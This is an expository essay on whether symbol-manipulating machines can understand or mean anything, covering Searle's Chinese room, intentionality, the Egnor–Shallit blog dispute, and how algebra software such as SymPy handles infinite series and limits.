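# Whether machines that manipulate symbols can understand and mean anything

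## The question and its terms

Whether a machine that manipulates symbols can understand them is a question in the philosophy of mind. People ask it mostly about computers, which work by changing patterns according to rules, but the question is older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk into like a mill. He held that a visitor would find only parts working on one another and nothing to explain a perception. The modern debate grew out of papers by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 and the philosopher John Searle in 1980, and it continues. In Mind Matters' *Why the Human Mind Is Not and Cannot Be a Meat Computer* (2025), Robert J. Marks and Eric Holloway argued that the theory of the mind as a computer is mathematically impossible.

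Two claims recur in this debate. The first is that a program can handle infinity by rules without understanding it. An algebra program such as Maple or SymPy, which transforms mathematical expressions by rules, can give the exact sum of an infinite series, but few people would say it has an idea of the infinite. The second claim is that the brain is a material thing, so a machine made of matter arranged in the right way could also have a mind.

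In a March 2020 blog post, *The Mind Is the Opposite of a Computer*, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor wrote that every thought is about something, while computation has no meaning in itself. He added that abstract thought cannot arise from the brain or any other material organ. The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied that month in *Yet More Unsubstantiated Claims by Egnor*. He wrote that the result the algebra software Maple gives for a mathematical series obviously has meaning, and that abstract thought, as far as anyone knows, is brain activity like any other.

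The posts' claims about the algebra program and the brain are compatible, though they seem to conflict when read side by side. The first is about what following rules amounts to, and the second is about what matter can do. Someone can hold both that Maple understands nothing and that a future artefact, built more like a brain, would understand a great deal. Searle defended roughly this combination in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

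### Three conclusions

The two claims bear on different conclusions, which people often run together:

- Some machine could think.
- A digital computer could think.
- A computer could think just by running the right program.

Searle ended his paper by posing all of these as questions and answering them. He said that a machine could obviously think, since people are machines of that kind, and that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like theirs could think too. He agreed that a digital computer could also think, in a trivial sense: if "digital computer" covers anything that some program correctly describes at some level, then people are digital computers, and people think. But he denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program, and he supported this answer with the Chinese room, his thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following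 a rulebook. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) complained that the question about programs had replaced the question about machines, although the two are completely different.

In the more ordinary sense, a "digital computer" is an electronic machine on a desk or in a data centre, and saying that one could think is a substantive claim. Such a machine might think partly because of its program and partly because of something else, such as the cameras and limbs attached to it or the physics of its parts.

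The conclusions run from weak to strong. If running the right program were enough for thinking, then a digital computer that ran it would think, and a digital computer is a machine. The reverse inferences fail, since a machine that thinks need not be a digital computer, and a digital computer that thinks need not do so just because it runs the right program. The fact that brains are material supports at most the conclusion that some machine could think. The observation about the algebra program, even if it held for every program anyone could write, would count only against the claim that running a program is enough.

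### Symbols and rules

A *symbol*, in the sense this debate needs, is a mark or physical state that a system handles according to its shape or type, whatever it may stand for. A small game shows what that means. The player starts with a row of letters, say `aabaaac`, and looks only at the leftmost one:

1. If it is an `a`, erase it and write an `a` at the right-hand end of the row.
2. If it is a `b`, erase it.
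3. If it is a `c`, erase it and stop.

From `aabaaac` the row becomes `abaaaca`, `baaacaa`, `aaacaa`, `aacaaa`, `acaaaa`, `caaaaa` and finally `aaaaa`. A child who had never heard of numbers could play this game without a mistake, yet it is addition in tally marks. If we read each `a` as one tally, `b` as "plus" and `c` as "equals", the player has worked out that 2 + 3 = 5. With *m* tallies before the `b` and *n* after it, play always stops after *m* + *n* + 2 moves and leaves *m* + *n* tallies.

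*Syntax* is the form of the symbols and the rules for combining and changing them, here the shapes of the three letters and the three rules. *Semantics* is what the symbols stand for and what makes sentences built from them true or false. The starting row and the result, written together, are `aabaaacaaaaa`. On the tally reading, this is a true sentence, 2 + 3 = 5. If `b` means "minus" instead, the same row is false. If a run of *n* letters stands for 2ⁿ and `b` means "times", the row is true again, but it means 4 × 8 = 32. The moves are identical on every reading, so a player who attends only to the letters cannot tell which reading somebody else has in mind.

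A *formal system* is a set of symbols with rules that one can follow without knowing what the symbols stand for. Searle explains that "formal" here means only that one can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes. The idea comes from mathematical logic. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recall how logicians came to treat logic, and with it all of mathematics, as "a game played with meaningless tokens", and how the subject first advanced by setting aside everything that seemed relevant to meaning. An algebra program is the same kind of system as the letter game, with vastly more rules.

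*Implementation* is the relation between a program and a physical system that runs it. A computer chip can implement the letter game, and so can a child with a pencil or a clerk who moves beads of three colours along a string.

### Being about something

A player who knows only the rules can write `aaaaa` and not mean five by it. Philosophers call what is missing *intentionality*, the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. The word has little to do with doing things on purpose, since an intention to go out is only one of many states that are about something. Franz Brentano brought the term back from medieval philosophy in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He wrote that every mental phenomenon points towards an object: in judgement one affirms or denies something, in love one loves something, in desire one desires something. He thought that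 no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. The object need not exist. A search for the largest prime number is about the largest prime, even though there isn't one.

Later writers disagree about what has intentionality. Egnor sides with Brentano, and an article on Mind Matters (2021) describes his position as the view that mental states are always intentional and computation by its nature never is. Searle ascribes intentionality only to certain mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and not to an anxiety that isn't directed at anything.

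Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining has *original* intentionality, because it is about the weather whether or not anybody interprets it. The printed word "rain" is about the weather only because English speakers use it that way; if they had used those four letters for bread, the word would be about bread. Intentionality that depends on someone's use or interpretation in this way is called *derived*. Much of the dispute depends on this distinction, though not every philosopher accepts that it is sound enough to rely on.

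It clears up part of the quarrel between the two bloggers, for example. In *Jeffrey Shallit, a computer scientist, doesn't know how computers work* (2020), Egnor compares a computer with a printed copy of *Hamlet*. Shakespeare and the reader understand the lines, but the paper, ink and press do not. He concludes that all the meaning in a computation comes from the people who program and use it. This amounts to the claim that computers have only derived intentionality, though he does not use the term. Searle had made the same point about tools in general, since he thought people extend their own intentionality to them. Even if this is right, Shallit can still be correct that Maple's answer has a meaning, because a printed word has one too. The remaining disagreement is over whether any state of a computer could be about something in its own right.

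A related term is *grounding*, which means whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for, other than more symbols. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary written entirely in a language they cannot read finds only more words they cannot understand. Hearing the word "rain" while standing in the rain is the kind of connection people have in mind when they talk about grounding.

### Four senses of "understanding"

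"Understanding" is the most troublesome word in the debate, because people use it for at least four things, and it is possible to have one without another. The rule that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² can illustrate all four. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 4², or 16.

One sense of "understanding" is *competent performance*. Asked for the sum of the first fifty odd numbers, a pupil squares 50 and answers 2,500. If she gets every such question right, she understands the topic in this sense, and so does a calculator programmed with the formula. Searle would not call the calculator's case understanding. He grants that people say an adding machine "knows how" to add, but he takes this as a metaphor, like saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Counting performance as one sense of the word does not settle whether he is right, but it keeps people who use the word in that sense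 from talking past him.

The pupil may still lack a *grasp of why* the rule holds. She would have it if she saw that adding an L-shaped border of three dots to a single dot makes a two-by-two square, that adding a border of five to that square makes a three-by-three square, and that each new border needs two more dots than the last.

*Knowledge of what the symbols refer to* is another kind of knowledge. It is knowing that "2,500" stands for a certain number, and that "odd" describes numbers that leave a remainder when divided by two. The child playing the letter game lacks this knowledge. In a plainer example from Searle, a computer prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", but in his view the computer has no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything.

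And there is the *conscious experience of comprehending*, the moment when the dots fall into place and the pattern suddenly looks obvious.

Any of these can occur without some of the others. The pupil with the formula performs well but may have no idea why it works. Many people know what every sign in Fermat's Last Theorem refers to but cannot explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians have felt they saw right through a proof that later turned out to contain a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who does not tie understanding to consciousness could hold that a running program creates understanding without any conscious experience. It also notes that an elaborate robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any human language.

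Understanding also comes in degrees. Searle said he understood English best, French less well, German less still, and Chinese not at all. He thought these degrees did not matter to his argument, because there are clear cases of both understanding and its absence. The different senses of the word matter more. If one person says an algebra program understands infinity because its answers are right, and another says it doesn't because it has no experience of seeing the point, they are using the word in different senses and have not yet disagreed.

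### The positions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing wanted to avoid arguing over words. He wrote that settling "Can machines think?" by looking at how people commonly use "machine" and "think" would turn it into a matter for an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. The modern *Turing test* is simpler. A machine passes if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Both versions directly test performance, and people disagree about whether success would be evidence of anything more.

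A quarter of a century later Newell and Simon proposed a theory of what it takes to perform that well. Their *physical symbol system* is a machine that contains physical patterns (symbols), structures built out of them (expressions), and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. Any general-purpose computer comes close to being one. Their hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that anything which shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" means action of the same scope as a human being's. In any real situation, and within some limits of speed and complexity, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends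 and adapts to the demands of its environment.

They offered this as an empirical claim, like the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and granted that it could be false. The claim is about behaviour and doesn't cover experience. Their symbols are also not just the bare tokens of the letter game, because they can designate objects. By their definition, an expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. Whether designation in this sense amounts to original intentionality is a further question.

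The remaining positions concern what a mind is. *Functionalism* is the view that a state is a pain or a belief because of what it does, not what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such states to a doorstop, which is a doorstop because it holds the door, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can therefore allow that extraterrestrials with nothing like a human nervous system feel pain. *Computationalism* is the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations. It is a special case of functionalism because it defines mental states by their role in processing information. A functionalist can reject it by holding that some of the relevant roles are not computational.

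*Strong AI* is Searle's name for the claim he set out to refute, that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". It is the last of the three conclusions above, that running the right program is enough. Searle had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. His *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* separates both from what he calls cognitivism, the view that the brain is a digital computer. One can hold that view without believing that a program is all there is to having a mind. One can also accept Newell and Simon's 1976 hypothesis and reject strong AI, by denying that intelligent action is enough for a mind. Searle's target was an earlier paper of theirs, from 1963, which by his account claimed that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings.

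Searle's view is called *biological naturalism*. On this view, brains cause minds through their specific causal powers, which a program does not supply. He allowed that materials other than neurons could have such powers, so Martians might have minds even if their heads contained quite different stuff. He compared this question to whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll.

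## How an algebra program works with infinity

Shallit's example against Egnor was the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, whose terms are 1/*n*² for every positive integer *n*. When a user types `sum(1/n^2, n=1..infinity)`, Maple returns π²/6, which is about 1.645. The free program SymPy gives the same answer, and anyone can read its source code to see how it gets from the input to the result.

### From text to tree

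In SymPy the user types `summation(1/n**2, (n, 1, oo))`. The two asterisks mean "to the power of", and `oo`, a pair of letters o, is the program's name for infinity. The program turns this text into an *expression tree*, in which each operation sits above the things it applies to:

```
Sum
├─ Power
│  ├─ n
│  └─ -2
└─ Range
   ├─ n
   ├─ 1
   └─ oo
```

The division sign has gone, because SymPy stores 1/*n*² as *n* to the power −2.

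From here on the program only rewrites the tree. Each rule pairs a pattern with a replacement, and the program makes the replacement wherever part of the tree fits the pattern. For instance, *x* + 0 becomes *x*, whatever *x* is. Mathematica, a commercial program, works on the same principle. In *The Mathematica Kernel*, a talk about the software he helped to write, Lichtblau (2006) explained that the program evaluates an input repeatedly until the result stops changing. One of its methods for sums was to put the sum into a standard form and look that form up in a table.

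### The sum of 1/*n*²

SymPy's code reaches the answer by a series of pattern matches:

1. It checks for easy cases. If the range held only a few dozen terms, for example, SymPy would simply add them up.
2. It tries to split the term into simpler fractions. Here there is nothing to split.
3. It compares the term with the pattern "summation variable to some power". The term fits, with −2 as the power.
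4. For a power of −2 and a range that starts at 1, the rule replaces the sum with H(∞, 2) − H(0, 2). H(*m*, 2) is short for 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*m*², so H(0, 2) has no terms and becomes 0.
5. H(∞, 2) becomes ζ(2). The *zeta function* ζ(*s*) is the sum of 1/*n*ˢ over all whole numbers *n* from 1 upwards, provided *s* is greater than 1.
6. Because 2 is even, ζ(2) fits a rule that replaces it with a closed formula.

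The formula, from SymPy's *Riemann zeta and related function*, the part of the code that deals with ζ, is

ζ(*s*) = −(2π*i*)ˢ × *B*ₛ / (2 × *s*!)

Here *i* is the square root of −1, *s*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *s*, and *B*ₛ is a Bernoulli number, one of a sequence of fractions that arise in formulas for sums of powers such as 1² + 2² + … + *n*². *The Bernoulli Numbers, Power Sums, and Zeta Values* explains that they also appear in Leonhard Euler's evaluation of ζ at even numbers. Each Bernoulli number can be calculated from the ones before it. With *B*₀ = 1 and *B*₁ = −1/2, the equation 1 + 3*B*₁ + 3*B*₂ = 0 gives *B*₂ = 1/6. For *s* = 2, (2π*i*)² is −4π², so the formula gives 4π² × 1/6 divided by 4, which is π²/6.

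SymPy never adds up any of the series, so it doesn't compute that the first ten terms come to about 1.55 or the first thousand to about 1.644. It doesn't check whether the series approaches a finite value either, because its programmers have already sorted the powers into cases. If the range is infinite and the power is zero or positive, as in 1 + 2 + 3 + …, a line of code immediately returns the infinity symbol.

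The program also contains no justification for the formula. If someone changed the 2 in the denominator to a 3, the program would return π²/9 from then on, without warning. Lean, by contrast, is a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Its community-maintained library proves the Bernoulli formulas using the fundamental theorem of calculus and integration by parts, and Lean would reject the altered formula. Whether a proof checker grasps why a theorem is true is a further question, since it also works by the form of the symbols.

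### Rules for the infinity symbol

SymPy treats `oo`, its symbol for infinity, as another leaf of the tree, with some rules of its own. Infinity plus 1 becomes infinity, and infinity minus infinity becomes `nan` ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. In code built on SymPy for the machine-learning library PyTorch, a few if-then lines handle powers of infinity, returning infinity for a positive exponent and zero for a negative one.

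These rules are based on how quantities behave as they grow. If *n* grows without limit, so does *n* + 1. But when two quantities both grow without limit, their difference depends on which quantities they are. For example, (*n* + 5) − *n* is always 5, while *n*² − *n* grows without limit, so no single value for ∞ − ∞ would suit every case. The people who wrote the rule knew this, but the program contains only the rule, not the reason for it.

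Other rules are a matter of choice. *Infinity in Calcium and Fungrim* (fredrikj, 2021) sets out the rules for Calcium, the developer's library for exact calculation, and calls its choice of special values "a pure matter of convention". Calcium has infinities with a direction, such as +∞ and −∞, and one without, which is its value for 1/0. Ordinary computer arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0, and dividing 1 by them gives +∞ and −∞ respectively. For the sine of infinity, Mathematica returns the interval from −1 to 1, because the sine keeps swinging between those values, while Calcium returns "undefined". The developers of the two programs chose different notations, and it would be odd to call that a difference of opinion about infinity between the programs.

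### A limit by Gruntz's algorithm

Rules like these are too weak for many limits, such as that of eˣ/(eˣ + *x*) as *x* grows without bound. Substituting ∞ for *x* gives ∞/(∞ + ∞), then ∞/∞, which is undefined. Yet the fraction approaches 1, and at *x* = 10 it is already about 0.9995.

Many algebra programs find such limits with an algorithm named after Dominik Gruntz. It begins by ranking the parts of the expression by how fast they change. *The Gruntz Algorithm*, a manual page for the SymPy offshoot Diofant, defines *f* as dominating *g* when the limit of log|*f*|/log|*g*| is infinite. For example, eˣ dominates *x* because log eˣ is *x*, and *x*/log *x* grows without bound. A comment in SymPy's code ranks 2, *x*, eˣ, e^(*x*²) and e^(eˣ) in ascending order. Functions that differ only by a power, such as *x* and *x*², rank equally, and so do eˣ and e⁻ˣ.

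The next step is to choose an expression ω from the fastest class. The manual for REDUCE, another algebra program, requires ω to be positive and to shrink towards zero. In the example e⁻ˣ will do. The program then writes everything in that class in terms of ω, so eˣ becomes 1/ω, and expands the result as a series:

eˣ/(eˣ + *x*) = (1/ω)/(1/ω + *x*) = 1/(1 + *x*ω) = 1 − *x*ω + *x*²ω² − …

As *x* grows, ω shrinks too fast for any power of *x* to offset, so every term after the 1 goes to 0 and the limit is 1. In general, the limit depends on the lowest power of ω in the series. If that power is positive, the limit is 0. If it is negative, the limit is infinite, with the sign of the coefficient. If it is zero, as it is here, the program takes the limit of the coefficient, by the same method if necessary.

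A person can carry out this procedure with pencil and paper without ever picturing *x* going to infinity. According to *Verified Real Asymptotics in Isabelle/HOL*, algebra programs typically solve problems of this kind in fractions of a second, whereas the first formal proof of one such statement in the proof assistant Isabelle was 700 lines long. The paper describes work intended to make Isabelle almost as automatic while still producing a proof that a machine can check.

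### Renaming infinity

If someone replaced `oo` with `walrus` throughout SymPy's code and in everything its users type, the series would run from 1 to walrus, walrus plus 1 would become walrus, and SymPy would follow the same steps to the same answer, π²/6. SymPy sometimes makes a similar substitution itself, replacing the user's *n* with a stand-in symbol that has suitable properties before it works out a sum, then restoring *n* at the end.

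David Hilbert made the same point about geometry. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, recalls his remark that correct reasoning about points, lines and planes should stay correct if "tables, chairs, and beer mugs" replace them. Henri Poincaré understood this view and disliked it. He wrote in 1908 that it meant one need not know what a theorem means to prove it, and that one might as well replace geometry with a machine that takes in axioms and turns out theorems, like the legendary one in Chicago that takes in live pigs and turns out sausages.

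In practice, renaming a quantity can change the program's answer. Lichtblau reported that one of Mathematica's equation solvers returned different numbers of solutions depending on whether he called a quantity `uu` or `u[x,y]`, because the program sorts its variables internally and the two names sort differently. This is hardly a sign that the program responds to meaning, since only the name had changed.

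The renaming test shows that the only thing about the symbol that affects the program's results is the rules for using it. The test leaves open whether following the right rules could be enough to give a symbol a meaning. German mathematicians who write *unendlich* get the same results as English ones who write "infinite", and nobody concludes from this that either group understands nothing.

### Where the rules fail

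Many rules of algebra hold only under conditions that programs do not always check. The square root of *x*² is *x* if *x* is 3, but not if *x* is −3. Mathematica ignores special cases when it simplifies, which fredrikj considers a fundamental problem. As a result, substituting a value before simplifying can give a different answer from substituting it afterwards.

Lichtblau gave the example of eᵃ × eᵇ, which simplifies to eᵃ⁺ᵇ for all numbers *a* and *b*. If *a* is ∞ and *b* is *i*π, the product is −∞, because e^(*i*π) is −1. But if the program simplifies first, the exponent becomes ∞ + *i*π. Adding a finite number to ∞ gives ∞, so the answer becomes +∞. Both rules are sensible, but using them together loses the minus sign. Lichtblau added that Mathematica began to get the corresponding limit right only in 2003. A pupil who had memorized both rules without learning why they hold could easily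 make the same mistake.

A well-designed program attaches the condition to its answer. For 1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ + …, SymPy returns 1/(1 − *x*) if the absolute value of *x* is below 1, and otherwise leaves the sum as it is. Without that condition, *x* = 2 would give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … = −1. The zeta function needs similar care. SymPy gives ζ(−1) as −1/12, because mathematicians have extended ζ to numbers for which the original series has no finite sum. Putting *s* = −1 into that series gives 1 + 2 + 3 + …, which makes −1/12 look like its total. A SymPy routine that checks whether a sum matches ζ therefore returns its result only on the condition that *s* is greater than 1. Even so, according to the documentation for SymPy's convergence test, users must first make sure that a sum is well defined.

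Other errors occur because it is hard to tell whether an expression is zero. Gruntz's algorithm has to find the leading term of a series, which requires knowing which coefficients are zero. Lichtblau asked Mathematica for the limit of e^(−*cx*) as *x* grows, where *c* is √2 + √3 − √(5 + 2√6) + 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The square roots cancel exactly, since (√2 + √3)² is 5 + 2√6. That leaves *c* equal to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is positive, so the limit is 0. Mathematica treated *c* as zero and returned 1.

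Calcium is more cautious. At its default precision, it cannot determine whether 1 − e^(−e^(−10000)) is zero, so it stops with an error message when asked. Its developer, fredrikj, gave it separate values for "undefined", when no answer would make sense, and "unknown", when an answer may exist but the software cannot find it.

These programs will always have such gaps. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all values of *x*. The class consists of ordinary expressions, namely all those one can build from *x*, the rational numbers, π and the natural logarithm of 2 by adding, subtracting, multiplying, and applying the sine, exponential and absolute value functions, nested to any depth.

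The proof turns questions about whole numbers into questions about these expressions. Because sin(π*x*) is zero exactly when *x* is a whole number, the sine can pick out the whole numbers. For any equation of a suitable kind, one can use it to construct a function *f* that is less than 1 somewhere if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and nowhere otherwise. The expression |*f* − 1| − (*f* − 1) is positive wherever *f* is less than 1 and zero elsewhere, so it is zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A perfect test for zero would therefore determine which of the equations have solutions, and logicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

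Mathematica could have avoided the wrong limit despite Richardson's theorem, because exact tests exist for numbers made from square roots and fractions. Lichtblau explained that the program uses a fallible test for speed. The theorem also does not show that mathematicians are better off than programs. It applies to every method that follows fixed rules, and nobody has shown that people have another kind of method that works for the whole class.

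### The exchange between Egnor and Shallit

Shallit wrote on his blog, *Recursivity*, and Egnor wrote in Mind Matters, and neither is neutral. Mind Matters belongs to the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which campaigns for human exceptionalism, the view that people differ in kind from animals and machines. The donation appeal beneath Egnor's article includes the phrase "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Shallit has attacked the intelligent design movement on his blog for years and introduces Egnor as a creationist.

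As Egnor described it, when Shallit types his sum, each key sets off a pattern of electrons that a programmer arranged in advance, these patterns lead to another one on the screen, and Shallit reads it as the answer. Egnor's claim that the meaning comes from people fits SymPy's route to π²/6 fairly well, since Euler found the formula, a programmer typed it in, and a user reads the result. His comparison with a printed copy of *Hamlet* fits less well, because Shakespeare had thought of every line in the book, while nobody needs to have thought of an algebra program's output before it appears. For ζ(1000), SymPy returns an enormous fraction times π¹⁰⁰⁰, which its programmers have probably never seen. They supplied a general rule, and the machine used it to calculate this value.

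Shallit's second example was the weather forecast. He asked how short-term forecasts could be so accurate if the computations behind them had no meaning. Egnor replied that people take the measurements, write the programs and interpret the results, and that a computer doesn't know whether it is raining. This explains how the numbers in the machine came to match the weather, but they would still match it if everyone stopped reading the forecasts. A barometer also tracks the weather, though, and few people would say that it understands anything. The forecast is still a better example for Shallit than the series is, because instruments connect the numbers to actual wind and rain, and nothing comparable connects `oo` to infinity.

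Shallit also appealed to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but that was never built. She wrote that the engine could arrange quantities "as if they were letters or any other general symbols", and might even print its results in algebraic notation, although people imagined that its processes must be arithmetical because it gave its results in numbers. She was anticipating programs like Maple. *An Enchantress of Number* describes how she set out a procedure for the engine to compute Bernoulli numbers, which SymPy needs for π²/6.

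The passage doesn't refute Egnor, though Shallit thought it did. Lovelace was correcting the belief that a machine can only do arithmetic, and Egnor was right to reply that she did not address whether it thinks. A machine might handle general symbols without any idea of what they stand for. Lovelace also wrote in the same notes that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and Turing counted this remark among the objections to thinking machines.

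Shallit did better against another of Egnor's arguments, that a word processor does not care about the opinions people express with it. Caring about a text is different from understanding it. Shallit replied that a secretary who types letters may not care what they say either, but nobody infers from this that the secretary has no mind.

Egnor then pointed out that the word "lie" produces the same electrical pattern whether the writer means "recline" or "tell a falsehood". But he granted that programmers have made word processors respond differently to the word in different contexts, so such a program no longer processes the two cases the same way. His argument then rests on the claim that people put the distinction there. That alone can't settle whether the machine understands, since teachers also put many distinctions into their pupils, who come to understand them. Whether a machine's meaning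 always comes from the people around it depends on what gives any state a meaning, which neither man discussed.

### How far the example reaches

SymPy handles the series competently. There is little reason to say it grasps why the answer is right, because its code contains the formula without a derivation. Its only connection to infinity is its rules for `oo`, so it knows what the symbol refers to only if following those rules is enough to know that. Neither Egnor nor Shallit offered evidence that an algebra program experiences understanding.

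Shallit might object to this way of arguing. In *Yet Another Bad Analysis of AI* (2025), he complained that critics of AI use words like "understand" without giving a test for them, and that they dismiss a machine's thinking as "just" some mechanical process, a habit he traced back to Leibniz's mill. He had earlier written, in *Yet Another Crappy Analysis of AI* (2023), that a five-year-old and a retired soldier both understand the word "duty", but not equally well.

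He is right that the existence of a mechanism doesn't rule out understanding. If it did, a complete account of the brain would show that people understand nothing either. But SymPy's particular mechanism does count against it, as a comparison with a student shows. A student who grasps why the series has a finite sum can explain it to someone else, notice when a rule no longer applies, and cope when the problem changes in a way the textbook didn't cover. SymPy can't even take in a request for an explanation, and it can check a rule's conditions only as far as its programmers wrote them in. One can still credit it with a small degree of understanding, but then the word means little more than competent performance.

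So a system can give correct answers about infinity and lack understanding in the richer senses, which means that right answers in a narrow field do not prove understanding. The shortcomings of SymPy and similar programs do not show that no program could understand, however. Another program might store the derivations along with the formulas, check every condition and answer questions about its reasons. Anyone who thinks that such a program would still understand nothing needs an argument that does not depend on what the program cannot do.

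## The Chinese room argument

In 1980, Searle argued that even if a program answered questions as well as a person does, a computer running it would understand nothing. His argument therefore does not depend on the program making mistakes.

### Schank's restaurant stories

John Searle aimed the argument at a new kind of software from the 1970s. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories, and some researchers claimed that these programs understood English.

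In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. In another, a man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. Neither story mentions eating, but anyone who knows about restaurants will say that the first man didn't eat his hamburger and the second did. Schank's programs gave the same answers because his team had given them "scripts", stored outlines of what usually happens in such places.

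According to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. He was careful not to attribute these claims to Schank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does quote Schank as writing in 1978 that his program SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge", but Schank meant only that SAM could construct a chain of causes representing the story's events. By 2015 he was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something".

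### The man in the room

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and he isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese symbols, with rules in English for matching the symbols of one batch with those of another by their shapes. The rules also tell him which shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the English rules the program, and what he hands back the answers.

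After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. In a later version, from 1990, someone asks him in Chinese what his favourite colour is. He hands back symbols that mean he likes blue best but also likes green, without knowing that the question was about colours.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. To a reader outside, his answers in both languages are equally good. He knows what the English words mean, but he answers in Chinese without knowing what the symbols refer to or having any experience of comprehending them. Searle concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks when he is working in Chinese.

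Searle was more cautious about the second claim, that the program explains human understanding. He said he had not disproved the idea that understanding English is also a matter of manipulating symbols, only more of it, but he thought nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

Writers before Searle had imagined people doing a computer's work. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program that a person could carry out by hand without knowing how to play chess. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, under the name A. Dneprov, published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Searle used the idea to test theories of the mind. If a theory holds that doing certain things produces understanding, we can imagine doing them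 ourselves and ask whether we would understand.

### Two versions of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a claim by drawing a false consequence from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese, C, such that any system that runs C thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run C without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
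3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises because the first premise covers *any* system that runs C, so one system that runs C without understanding is enough to refute strong AI. The word "thereby" excludes understanding that comes from something other than running the program. If the man in the room had grown up in Beijing, he would understand Chinese, but not because he was following the rules.

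The second premise assumes that the man runs C. Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, came to deny this. He argued in 1991 that a machine runs a program only if each symbol directly causes what happens next, with nobody in between to read it and act on it. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met. Fodor's condition would mean that the child who plays the letter game with a pencil isn't running the game's program, which is hard to believe.

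In 1984 Searle gave a more general version with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, which is to say that they consist of syntax.
2. Minds have contents, which is to say that they have semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So a program alone neither amounts to a mind nor guarantees one.

Few people reject the second premise. Some critics reject the first, arguing that a running program is a physical process as well as a formal one. The Chinese room is meant to support the third. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's original case rests on this third premise and the claim that brains cause minds.

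In his 1990 article, Searle said both that the room had demonstrated the third premise and that the premise was "at one level" true by definition. A symbol's shape is certainly different from its meaning, and that may be a matter of definition, but it doesn't settle whether a sufficiently complicated process of handling shapes could give rise to meaning.

Searle also imagined the man reading the Chinese symbols as chess moves while someone at the window read them as stock market predictions, and asked which meaning the system would then be producing. The letter game, whose rows can be read as addition or as multiplication, raises the same difficulty on a tiny scale. Searle did not work out the chess reading, and it would be hard to find a reading that turned a long conversation in Chinese into sensible chess.

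### The systems reply

Some critics accept Searle's verdict on the room but argue that a different machine could understand, such as a robot with cameras and limbs or a computer that simulates a brain neuron by neuron. Others ask how we know that anybody else understands, if not from behaviour. In the most common reply, critics leave the room as it is and accept that the man knows no Chinese.

According to this *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the book of rules, the stores of symbols and the paper he uses to keep track of his work. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out instructions. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that this particular room understands nothing, but they thought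 it was a mistake to argue from the part to the whole. They pointed out that no neuron in a brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

Searle found the systems reply hard to take seriously. He wrote that if a man doesn't understand Chinese, it is strange to suppose that the man together with some bits of paper does. He once asked a supporter of the reply whether the room understands Chinese, and the supporter said yes.

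Searle also argued from a variation of the case in which the man memorises the rules and all the symbols, does the calculations in his head and works outdoors. No part of the system then lies outside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either, because it is "just a part of him".

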